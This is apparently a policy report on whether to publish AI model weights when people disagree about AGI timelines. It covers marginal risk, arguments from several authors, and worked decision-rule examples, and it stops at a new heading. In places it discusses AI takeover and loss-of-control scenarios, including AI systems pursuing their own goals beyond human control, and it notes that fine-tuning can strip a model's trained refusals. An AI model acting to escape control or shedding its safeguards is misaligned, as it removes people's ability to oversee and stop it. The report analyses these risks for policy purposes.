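# Releasing AI model weights when people disagree about how soon AGI will come

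## What a weight release is and what people believe about AGI timelines

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. A language model converts text into numbers, then does a very long series of multiplications and additions to predict what comes next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions are good. The largest models have more than a trillion weights, but these are still stored in files that anyone can copy. Whoever has the files and enough computing hardware can run the model or train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

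Developers make models available to the public in two main ways. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests over the internet. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call these published models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most come without the training data or code. Outsiders can run and alter such a model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

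### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that hosts its model can scan requests and answers, close the accounts of people who abuse the service, fix a fault for every user at once, and withdraw the model. Some of its safeguards are separate screening programs that run on its servers and are not part of the weights.

The developer has none of this control over a downloaded copy. It cannot see who runs the model or for what, spot a pattern of abuse, or trace a harmful use back to a person. It can publish a corrected version, but this only helps if people choose to install it. Hosted services can mark their output as machine-made, but someone running the model at home can leave the mark out. The only safeguards that remain after publication are behaviours the developer trained into the weights, such as refusing certain requests, and fine-tuning can remove those too.

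The loss is also permanent. A developer that hosts a model can still publish its weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations policy report on open-weight models, says that these models "cannot be contained" once released.

Hosting a model lets its developer control how people use it, but the developer still has to exercise that control. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, which eighteen people from AI companies, universities and civil society signed, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) warned that a hosted model loses much of its safety advantage if monitoring is lax. They described the monitoring of the time as immature and uneven. A fair comparison is therefore between publishing weights and hosting as companies actually practise it.

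### Benefits and dangers

Much of the case for publishing weights rests on research. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, and outside researchers can check a developer's claims far more thoroughly when they have the model. Publishing also helps privacy, because a hospital or a ministry can run a downloaded model on its own machines, offline if necessary, without sending data elsewhere. It helps competition, because a small company can build on a strong model without first paying to train one. Communities can adapt a model to a language or a trade that large companies neglect, and they do not depend on a foreign firm to keep the service running. Security teams can inspect and modify a model for defensive work on their own infrastructure. These benefits spread less widely when a model needs expensive hardware to run, even if its weights are open.

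The first danger is misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. Publishing the weights of these models would remove any safeguards that run on a server and leave the rest open to being weakened by fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the very largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and skill. But they also note that a person who strips a model's safeguards can pass the altered copy on,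 so only one capable group has to remove them, and others need only the means to run the model.

People disagree more about loss of control, meaning AI systems that pursue ends nobody intended and that people cannot stop. Publishing weights could make this worse because a developer can switch off a hosted model that misbehaves, but nobody can switch off every downloaded copy. Bateman and colleagues count autonomous, unintended action among the possible harms of weight release. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that openness increases because they see no substantial evidence that openness increases it, and they say they will add it if evidence appears. One of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself, so it has an interest in the answer. The two positions are compatible, because Tse and colleagues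 rely on what researchers have observed so far, while Bateman and colleagues consider what more capable models might do.

### Marginal risk

Very few of these dangers start from zero. Criminals had tools before any given model existed, and they will have others if its developer withholds it. Analysts therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it:

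marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

Marginal risk depends mostly on the second term, the baseline. A model that can find flaws in common software adds a great deal to what an attacker can do with a search engine, but the same model, with the same test scores, may add almost nothing if anyone could download a similar one last month. Bateman and colleagues endorsed marginal risk, together with marginal benefit, as the right measure for release decisions, but left the choice of baseline as an open problem. They also concluded in July 2024 that there was no compelling evidence that a major AI company had released an open model it clearly should not have. That conclusion covers the models of 2024, and both terms have changed since then, because models have become far more capable and open-weight models now trail the leading closed ones by less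 than a year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

### Timeline beliefs in late 2026

How much harm a release could do depends partly on where AI is heading. Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do at a computer. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This report uses "believer", without judgement, for someone who thinks that models of the present kind will probably lead to transformative AI soon, and "sceptic", also without judgement, for someone who thinks that they will not, or only over decades.

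Published forecasts from 2026 differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a poll of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events) taken between 20 April and 11 May. The panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that an AI system on commercial sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system has to do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

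People often quote the 2050 figure without mentioning that it assumes AGI will arrive this century. Someone who held both median views, an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does arrive this century, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, would put the overall chance by 2050 at about 40% and would reach 50% some years later. Still, the panel's experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact will rank with agriculture's or higher. Many of them evidently expect enormous change without expecting AI to beat professionals at every desk job first.

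In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training models from human feedback, and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and that people would be as helpless to stop them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at about 10% for the next year, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put it near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps.

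These figures are probabilities of a catastrophe, not forecasts of when a capability will arrive. Christiano gave a separate estimate for capability in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). He said there was a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, provided nobody slows down. Someone could accept that number and still reject his estimate of takeover risk, for instance because they are more hopeful about controlling AI.

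The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates sharply, updated their dates on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), their median dates for a "superhuman AI researcher" all fall in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to AGI in the plain sense above. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

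The forecasters attribute the change mainly to one piece of evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of that size by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive of the forecasters' model runs. A surprise like that should change a forecast, but the new dates depend heavily on a single estimate with a wide range.

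The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. One company could have a superhuman AI researcher, at great expense, years before anyone could buy an affordable AI that outperforms accountants and lawyers. But the definitions do not explain the whole gap, because AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would meet most of the panel's test, apart from price and commercial availability. The *AI 2027* group gives about even odds of such AI by the end of next year, whereas the panel's medians imply something like a 20% chance of its own milestone by 2039.

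Track records do not settle the matter either. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than came, with superforecasters among the furthest off. In the panel's own poll, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. One model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the poll was still open. But forecasts of short timelines have also shifted a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, gave a median date for AGI or a near equivalent of 2027 in mid-2024, 2028 in April 2025, and December 2030 in January 2026. Ten months after that, he was back to expecting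 a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Bengio and colleagues do not choose between short and long timelines, and call it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

### What "timelines" runs together

Believers and sceptics disagree about when AGI will come, whether present models lead to it, and how fast the last steps will go. The word "timelines" covers all three beliefs, which can vary independently.

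*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a late 2025 essay in Asterisk, explains the differences most clearly. Members of the AI 2027 team wrote it with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI will spread gradually, like electricity or the internet, and expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone will produce AGI in a laboratory by scaling up language models. They think it would take a long feedback loop with the real world. Their co-authors see current systems as early forms of AGI. This disagreement matters for release even when people agree on dates. Two people might both expect AGI in 2040, one through today's methods and the other through an approach not yet invented. Only the first has reason to treat a published model as a starting point for AGI.

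How much warning people get depends on how quickly the last steps toward AGI happen. *AI 2027* predicts a dramatic acceleration once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold it back. Even people who are confident that AGI is near may not know whether the final stretch will last months or most of a decade. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, Brendan Halstead of the *AI 2027* group adjusted his forecast of the time between AI that can replace a company's programmers and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. He gave equal weight to capping this period at two years, five years, ten years, or not at all, and in a quarter of cases he also set a minimum of six months.

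People who disagree this deeply about AGI can still agree on policy. The joint essay lists eleven points that both sides accept, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, but none concerns the publication of weights. Sceptics can accept an audit requirement because, if it proves pointless, it can lapse with only some wasted effort. Mistakes about releasing weights are more serious. Nobody can recall a published model if the believers turn out to be right, but if the sceptics are right, withholding it needlessly deprives researchers, small companies and whole countries of something useful for years. The question is whether any single release policy can be acceptable to people who disagree about when AGI will come, whether present models lead to it, and how fast the last steps will go.

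## What each view of timelines implies for releasing weights

Many people who expect AGI soon oppose publishing weights, and many sceptics support it. But some who expect AGI soon would allow most releases, and some people with no interest in AGI want limits now. The reasons these two groups give mostly concern attackers, defenders and governments. The date of AGI matters less to them than people usually assume.

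### Expecting superintelligence and opposing release

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue against release in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think states need a strategy now for superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but their argument about weights starts with terrorism. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. With AI guidance, a similar group could do far worse, and some models without safeguards already beat experts on virology tests.

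They argue that giving everyone the same tools would not restore the balance, because attackers have the advantage in the two fields that worry them most. An engineered pathogen would spread before anyone could develop a cure. Power grids and water systems run software that can go unpatched for years or decades, because the operator cannot interrupt the service or the supplier has gone out of business. But they note that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, resists attacks better, and they say technology that favours defenders should circulate widely.

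Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower, because terrorists are more likely than states to make bioweapons. They propose an international agreement not to publish models as capable as an expert virologist, and would also restrict open models with advanced cyberattack abilities.

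Someone who expects AGI in 2080 could accept every step of this argument. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that one person could release an agent that has no safeguards and that nobody could then stop. Their proposed limit doesn't depend on this worry, which applies only if AI is very capable.

Enforcement seems to be the agreement's weakest part. They consider it implausible to secure weights against the most capable states, so several governments would end up holding such models. The agreement would then work only if nobody under any of those governments published one. They expect self-interest to sustain it, as it did when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on dangerous materials. That is believable for virology but less so for hacking, because hacking skills overlap with the programming ability that every developer wants to sell.

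### Expecting AGI soon and tolerating release

Someone who expects AGI soon can also favour release. Suppose that publishing a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, and that such a pandemic kills 30 million people. That is 30,000 expected deaths a year, and allowing for worse pathogens or copycat attacks might raise the estimate to 100,000. But if an AI takeover would kill half of the 8 billion people alive, and release cut its probability by a hundredth of a percentage point, release would save 400,000 lives in expectation, equal to four years of deaths at the higher estimate.

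Publishing weights could make a takeover less likely by letting researchers outside the companies do safety work that needs the weights, and by letting the public and politicians see for themselves what AI can do. But outside researchers could also use the weights to make AI more capable, which might bring the danger sooner.

In this arithmetic, a takeover is so much worse than anything else that changing its probability by a hundredth of a percentage point, up or down, outweighs years of deaths. If publication makes a takeover even slightly more likely, the case for release fails. An effect that small seems very hard to measure, so the conclusion rests on a judgement about its direction. That judgement also depends on circumstances. Publishing would do less good if companies gave outside safety researchers deep access to hosted models, and it would probably do harm once a model could greatly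 speed up AI research or copy itself between machines and survive there.

By the same calculation, someone who takes the risk of AI takeover seriously has a stronger reason to publish weights than a sceptic who dismisses that risk but accepts the pandemic estimate. The sceptic has only the ordinary benefits of openness to weigh against the deaths. At $5 million a life, 30,000 deaths a year cost $150 billion, or somewhat more than 0.1% of world output. To justify publication, open weights would have to add that much each year beyond what the same model adds when its developer hosts it.

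The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, tolerates open weights for different reasons. He describes himself as neutral in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). A month before he wrote it, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Meta, had signed a letter supporting open weights. He knew of no AI safety organisation whose activism centred on opposing them.

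Alexander thinks open models add little to the risk of AI takeover for now. Nobody knows how to align AI (make it reliably do what people intend), so the big companies have not achieved any safety that hobbyists could undo. If the companies did solve alignment, their models would be about six months ahead of the best open ones and could help people prepare. In 2016, he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed that anyone with the algorithms could become a leading laboratory. Training now takes so much computing power that people can use an open model but cannot build a more advanced one.

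On misuse, he argues that governments are much more willing to react to disasters than to prepare for them, as they showed after 11 September and COVID-19. Criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but he thinks governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He also argues that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he expects that one AI-assisted anthrax campaign that killed two people would be enough to prompt a ban. An AI planning a takeover would give no such warning, so he thinks people who fear takeover should save their political capital for that risk.

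Alexander himself gives the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attacks between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent too, and that hacking alone will get people's attention.

A ban after the first attack would also leave the last model in the hands of everyone who had downloaded it. Alexander's argument therefore depends on the first small disaster happening while published models are still too weak to cause a large one. This is less likely the faster AI improves, so the argument better suits someone who expects slower progress than he does. He also takes comfort from Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents, where the median number of deaths in non-state attacks is zero, but a median is of very little use for estimating the risk of a rare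 attack that kills millions.

### Doubting AGI and favouring release

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the main sceptical case for open models in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that a model can't distinguish a marketer who asks for a persuasive email from a thief who asks for the same thing, so its developer must either train it to refuse both or let it help both. They think email filters, browser warnings and checks on people who order the materials for a bioweapon are better defences. Defenders can also use AI, as Google did when it added language models to its tools for finding bugs in open-source software.

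They oppose nonproliferation, their term for limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They think it would fail because the know-how is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper and criminals ignore licences. They also think it would do harm. If a few companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as worms spread among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And a society that relied on keeping models scarce would be unprepared when someone leaked the weights.

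Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero. They expect defences against misuse to also help against misaligned AI. The *AI 2027* team disputed this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025). They expected AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and eventually to become so capable that any list of things it cannot do would be irrelevant.

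Unlike that dispute, the one about misuse is not about timelines, as Kapoor and Narayanan made clear in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for them. Their view of misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on whether society builds up its defences.

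### Setting AGI aside and limiting release

Someone can therefore accept one half of Kapoor and Narayanan's worldview and reject the other, as they said in a 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The journalist Derek Thompson did this in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he agrees that AI has so far affected growth and employment like any other major technology. But he sees cyber and biological risks that even developers can't anticipate, and thinks these risks justify "extraordinary" rules on what companies may release.

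Kapoor and Narayanan's reply is mostly about what intervention would require. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies instead of the people who do the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even with enriched uranium as a bottleneck, and AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so a government determined to stop the spread would need ever stricter controls. They ask people in Thompson's position where they would stop, and whether they would restrict open weights or require approval for every new model.

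This is a fair question to ask Thompson, who was vague about the rules he had in mind. One answer is the agreement that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which applies only to models with a stated ability. Someone with no opinion about AGI could adopt it unchanged.

The 2026 essay is also less absolute than the 2025 one. It describes voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time, and it grants that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. It also concedes that the shift to AI-assisted cyberattacks will not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended.

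Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to limits on release. Their more damaging admission is that the US government's record on resilience is underwhelming. If the defences never arrive, their policy amounts to open models alone. They warn that policymakers who do not invest heavily in resilience will be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

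### The argument against compromise

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the two camps can't simply meet in the middle, because their whole worldviews differ and evidence is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. Some measures, such as transparency, help on either view, but on others the two views call for opposite actions. Limiting the spread of models might help contain a superintelligence, but it makes ordinary risks worse by concentrating the market. Society becomes more resilient to ordinary risks if policymakers encourage open models, but this might release a superintelligence that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor think expected-value calculations don't help either, because nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities, so policymakers need another way to choose.

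Some opponents of limits on releases also argue that the state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as a forecast of superintelligence. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit releases. Someone who believes the forecast could answer that publishing weights also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

The argument against compromise is a good objection to one rule for all models, but it doesn't rule out a compromise that treats models differently according to what they can do, or that changes over time. People who expect AGI soon lose little when someone publishes a model that is far too weak to escape human control, and sceptics gain something. The two sides conflict over the most capable models, and even there a delay of some months harms sceptics much less than a ban would.

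In fact, Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendation is something like that. They sort measures for resilience into four groups:

- Strengthening society in general, for instance by protecting the free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to respond, through research on AI risks, transparency from developers, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and better public understanding of AI.
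- Defences that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, incentives for defenders to use AI, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and reporting of harmful incidents.
- Measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. These include promoting competition, partly through open model releases, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one.

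They call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope everyone can agree on them. For the last group, they advise policymakers to proceed cautiously for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently.

This advice is sensible for most measures in the last group. A legislature can merge regulators or drop a competition policy. It can also stop future open releases, but it can do nothing about models people have already downloaded. So for weights, nearly all the protection has to come from caution rather than readiness to change course. Policymakers would have to notice the change before the release that matters.

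The best clue Narayanan and Kapoor give to what would show them they are wrong is recursive self-improvement, which they say in a footnote to their essay with the *AI 2027* authors would make them more likely to be wrong. They also plan to turn their system for testing AI agents into an early warning system that shows when agents cross important capability thresholds. An early warning would be useful because, as they wrote in the 2025 guide, if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly.

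### What the two camps agreed on

The joint essay in Asterisk grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Five of its eleven points are forecasts, and the other six concern safety and policy. Both sides agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would keep current AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They want AI to spread through the economy and want governments to watch for any company that tries to automate AI research in secret. They also call for more transparency about capabilities, safety measures and incidents, but not about weights.

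Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AGI that is also faster and cheaper than people. This gives believers a reason, though not a conclusive one, to accept the sceptics' approach to release for any model short of that point. The *AI 2027* side added that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier. A release also affects later years, because the weights will still be around in the period on which the two sides disagree.

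Some of the common ground is also out of date. The authors expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, but by late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The authors also expected that AI would be unable to work autonomously for long periods until strong AGI arrived. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, criticized Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. But they accepted that it added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work with little or no help for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks.

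The essay also predicted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* group agreed "only barely", with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, that group's forecasters gave roughly even odds of something close to strong AGI before 2028, so they would probably no longer endorse the essay's prediction. The policy points hold up better because they did not depend on the forecasts.

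In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, written for the research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement on goals instead. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living alongside it in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to make building this possible. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation at Fudan University, highlights their emphasis on keeping options open and on the interest that China and the United States share in preserving their capacity for self-determination.

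This is hard to turn into a rule about weights. Publishing a dangerous model permanently removes the option to withhold it. But a country that depends on foreign companies for hosted AI has lost some control over its future, and open weights are one way to regain it.

### The questions that divide the positions

People disagree about releasing weights mostly because they disagree about a few factual questions, and someone could change their mind about any of them without changing their forecast for AGI.

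- **Does a given capability help attackers or defenders more?** Hendrycks and colleagues say attackers, in biology and critical infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor say that automated bug-finding has tended to favour defenders. Both could be right, since a browser that updates every few weeks is a very different target from a water plant.
- **How long does withholding a model delay the people who would misuse it?** Alexander says about six months, and Kapoor and Narayanan say a few months at most. They almost agree on the number, but he sees a useful period of warning and they see a reason not to rely on limits.
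- **Would anyone use the time?** Hendrycks and colleagues want limits partly because they give governments time to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor think limits draw attention away from it. The US record suggests that governments may neglect resilience either way.
- **Will small disasters come before large ones?** Alexander's case for waiting depends on this, and on the first disaster coming before anyone publishes a model capable of a much worse one.
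- **Does outside work on open models do more for safety than for capability?** A believer who favours release to reduce the risk of takeover needs the answer to be yes.
- **Will defences outside the model still work against much more capable AI?** Narayanan and Kapoor think so. The *AI 2027* authors agree for weaker systems but expect such defences to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Here the date of AGI does matter, because it affects how soon someone could publish a model that puts those defences to the test.

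## Decision rules that do not need an agreed probability

Believers and sceptics could settle every question about attackers and defenders and still disagree about how likely today's models are to lead to transformative AI soon. The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, which is little help to people who can't agree on the probability. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in the RAND research summary *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this situation deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers do not know, or do not agree on, how likely future events are or which model of how their actions affect outcomes is correct.

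Economists and planners have proposed several rules for choosing under deep uncertainty. These rules sometimes lead to opposite policies for the same problem, as an invented example shows.

### A release decision with two futures

Suppose a developer has just trained a model and has three options. It can publish the weights now, hold them and offer only hosted access, or choose gated release, which means testing the model for dangerous abilities and publishing the weights only if it passes. Suppose also that there are two possible futures. In the slow future, this line of models stays an ordinary tool. In the fast future, it soon leads to transformative AI, and published copies do great harm.

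| Policy | Slow future | Fast future |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −60 |
| Gated release | +8 | −8 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary, and holding scores zero because it is the point of comparison. The scores for gated release depend on two assumed error rates for the test. In the slow future the model is harmless, but the test blocks 20% of harmless models (its false-alarm rate), so gated release keeps an average of 80% of the benefit of 10, or 8. In the fast future the model is dangerous, and the test passes about 13% of dangerous models (its miss rate), so gated release causes an average of 13% of the harm of 60, or about 8. Real miss rates are hard to estimate, partly because people can alter a model after they download it.

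The table leaves a lot out. Criminals could misuse a published model in the slow future too. And a believer who thinks that outside research on open models would help prevent an AI takeover might replace the −60 with a positive number.

If one policy did at least as well as another in both futures, and better in one of them, everyone could discard the worse policy. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree on this principle, called dominance, and the hard part is choosing among the policies it doesn't rule out. Here it rules out none of the three policies.

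With an agreed probability the choice would be easy. If p is the probability of the fast future, the expected values are:

- release now: 10(1 − p) − 60p = 10 − 70p
- gated release: 8(1 − p) − 8p = 8 − 16p
- hold: 0

Releasing now is best if p is below 3.7%, gated release is best from 3.7% to 50%, and holding is best above 50%. Even people who broadly agree could fall on opposite sides of a boundary. For example, the *AI 2027* forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028 at 35 to 65%. If they used that range for p, it would span the 50% boundary.

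Suppose a sceptic puts p at 1% and a believer puts it at 60%. The sceptic expects 9.3 from releasing now and 7.84 from the gate, so would give up 1.46 by accepting the gate. The believer expects 0 from holding and −1.6 from the gate, so would give up 1.6. By their own estimates, both would lose far more by giving in completely. The sceptic would lose 9.3 if the developer held the weights, and the believer would lose 32 if it published them at once.

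### Choosing by the worst case

The simplest rule that does not use p is maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. The worst cases are −60 for releasing now, −8 for the gate and 0 for holding, so holding is the maximin choice.

The worst-case rule would favour holding even if everyone thought the fast future had a one in a million chance. A better test would not change this. Even if the test missed only one dangerous model in 10,000, the gate's worst case would be −0.006, still below zero. A sceptic has no reason to accept a rule whose result can never be changed by evidence about timelines or by a better test.

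Maximin can also make a choice depend on costs that the choice does not affect. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives an example from energy planning. Britain may or may not switch its home heating to hydrogen. If it does, building the hydrogen network will be expensive whatever power stations the country has, but a planner who looks only at total costs in the worst future would let that expense influence the choice of power stations.

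The same thing can happen with weights. Suppose transformative AI would make everyone much richer whatever the developer does, which adds 100 to every number in the fast column. Releasing now then scores 40 in the fast future, the gate 92 and holding 100. The slow future is now the worst one for every policy, so maximin favours releasing now, although the differences between the policies have not changed. Maximin would therefore lead to opposite advice for a believer who expects AGI to go well for most people and one who expects it to go badly.

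A milder version of maximin considers a range of probabilities and chooses the policy whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) applies this to low-quality AI-generated content and concludes that deep uncertainty calls for more precaution, including higher taxes and stricter caps. In the release example, if p could be anywhere from 1% to 60%, the lowest expected values are −32 for releasing now, −1.6 for the gate and 0 for holding, so holding is still the best choice under this rule. If the range stops at 40%, the gate's lowest value is +1.6 and the gate becomes the best choice. The choice therefore depends on the highest estimate included, and the disagreement about p becomes one about whose estimates to include.

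### Choosing by regret

Regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available policy for the future that arrives:

regret = best payoff available in that future − payoff of the chosen policy

| Policy | Regret in slow future | Regret in fast future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Gated release | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Hold | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the gate. Adding 100 to every payoff in the fast column does not change the choice, because the best payoff in that column rises by the same amount. Unlike maximin, the rule also counts withholding a harmless model as a mistake, so a sceptic has more reason to accept it.

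Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret every year to decide which reinforcements of the electricity network to start, Anderson and Zachary report. They say the rule appeals to public bodies because it gives them a clear procedure, with no probabilities that a losing firm could call biased. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses minimax regret to compare climate policies across 100 different model structures, and finds that the rule favours faster cuts in emissions. The paper averages over the uncertain parameters within each structure and applies minimax regret only across structures. People who disagree about when AGI will come could similarly use probabilities for whatever they agree on, such as how often a test gives false alarms, and apply minimax regret only to the disputed timing.

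In the release example, though, minimax regret favors the gate only narrowly. The gate's regret in the fast future is 60 times the miss rate, and the largest regret from holding is 10, so the gate is better only if the miss rate is below one in six, or about 17%. The assumed rate is 13%. Two people who agreed to use minimax regret and agreed on every other number in the table could still disagree about the policy if one of them thought the test missed 20% of dangerous models.

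### How an option nobody chooses can change the result

A policy's largest regret depends on which other policies are on the list, including ones that nobody adopts. Suppose someone proposes that governments ban all training of this line of models. The ban would score −30 in the slow future, because it deprives everyone of a useful tool, and +30 in the fast future.

| Policy | Slow future | Fast future | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
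|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −60 | 60 | 90 |
| Gated release | +8 | −8 | 8 | 38 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Stop all training | −30 | +30 | | 40 |

Adding the proposal to stop all training raises the best payoff in the fast future from 0 to 30, so every other policy has 30 more regret there. Minimax regret now favours holding rather than the gate, even though it does not favour the added proposal, which may not be politically possible.

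Someone who wants the weights published can use the same trick by taking the training ban off the list and adding a huge subsidy for open models. The subsidy would score +80 in the slow future and −80 in the fast one. The largest regrets become 70 for releasing now, 72 for the gate, and 80 each for holding and the subsidy, so the advice is now to release.

Anderson and Zachary prove that someone can make any policy the minimax regret choice by adding a suitably designed option, as long as that policy is strictly the best on the original list in at least one future. They worry that firms competing for public contracts might submit one project only to help another. In AI policy, a lobbyist could do the same just by getting an extreme proposal onto the agenda.

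They also prove that, with three or more options, any continuous regret-based rule that is immune to irrelevant options amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities, which brings probabilities back into the decision. A partial remedy is to compare each policy with the median option instead of the best one, so that extreme proposals matter less. In the example, adding the subsidy then leaves the gate ahead, but adding the training ban makes it tie with holding. A more practical precaution is to settle the list of options before calculating regrets, leaving out any that nobody could carry out.

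### Testing a policy against many futures

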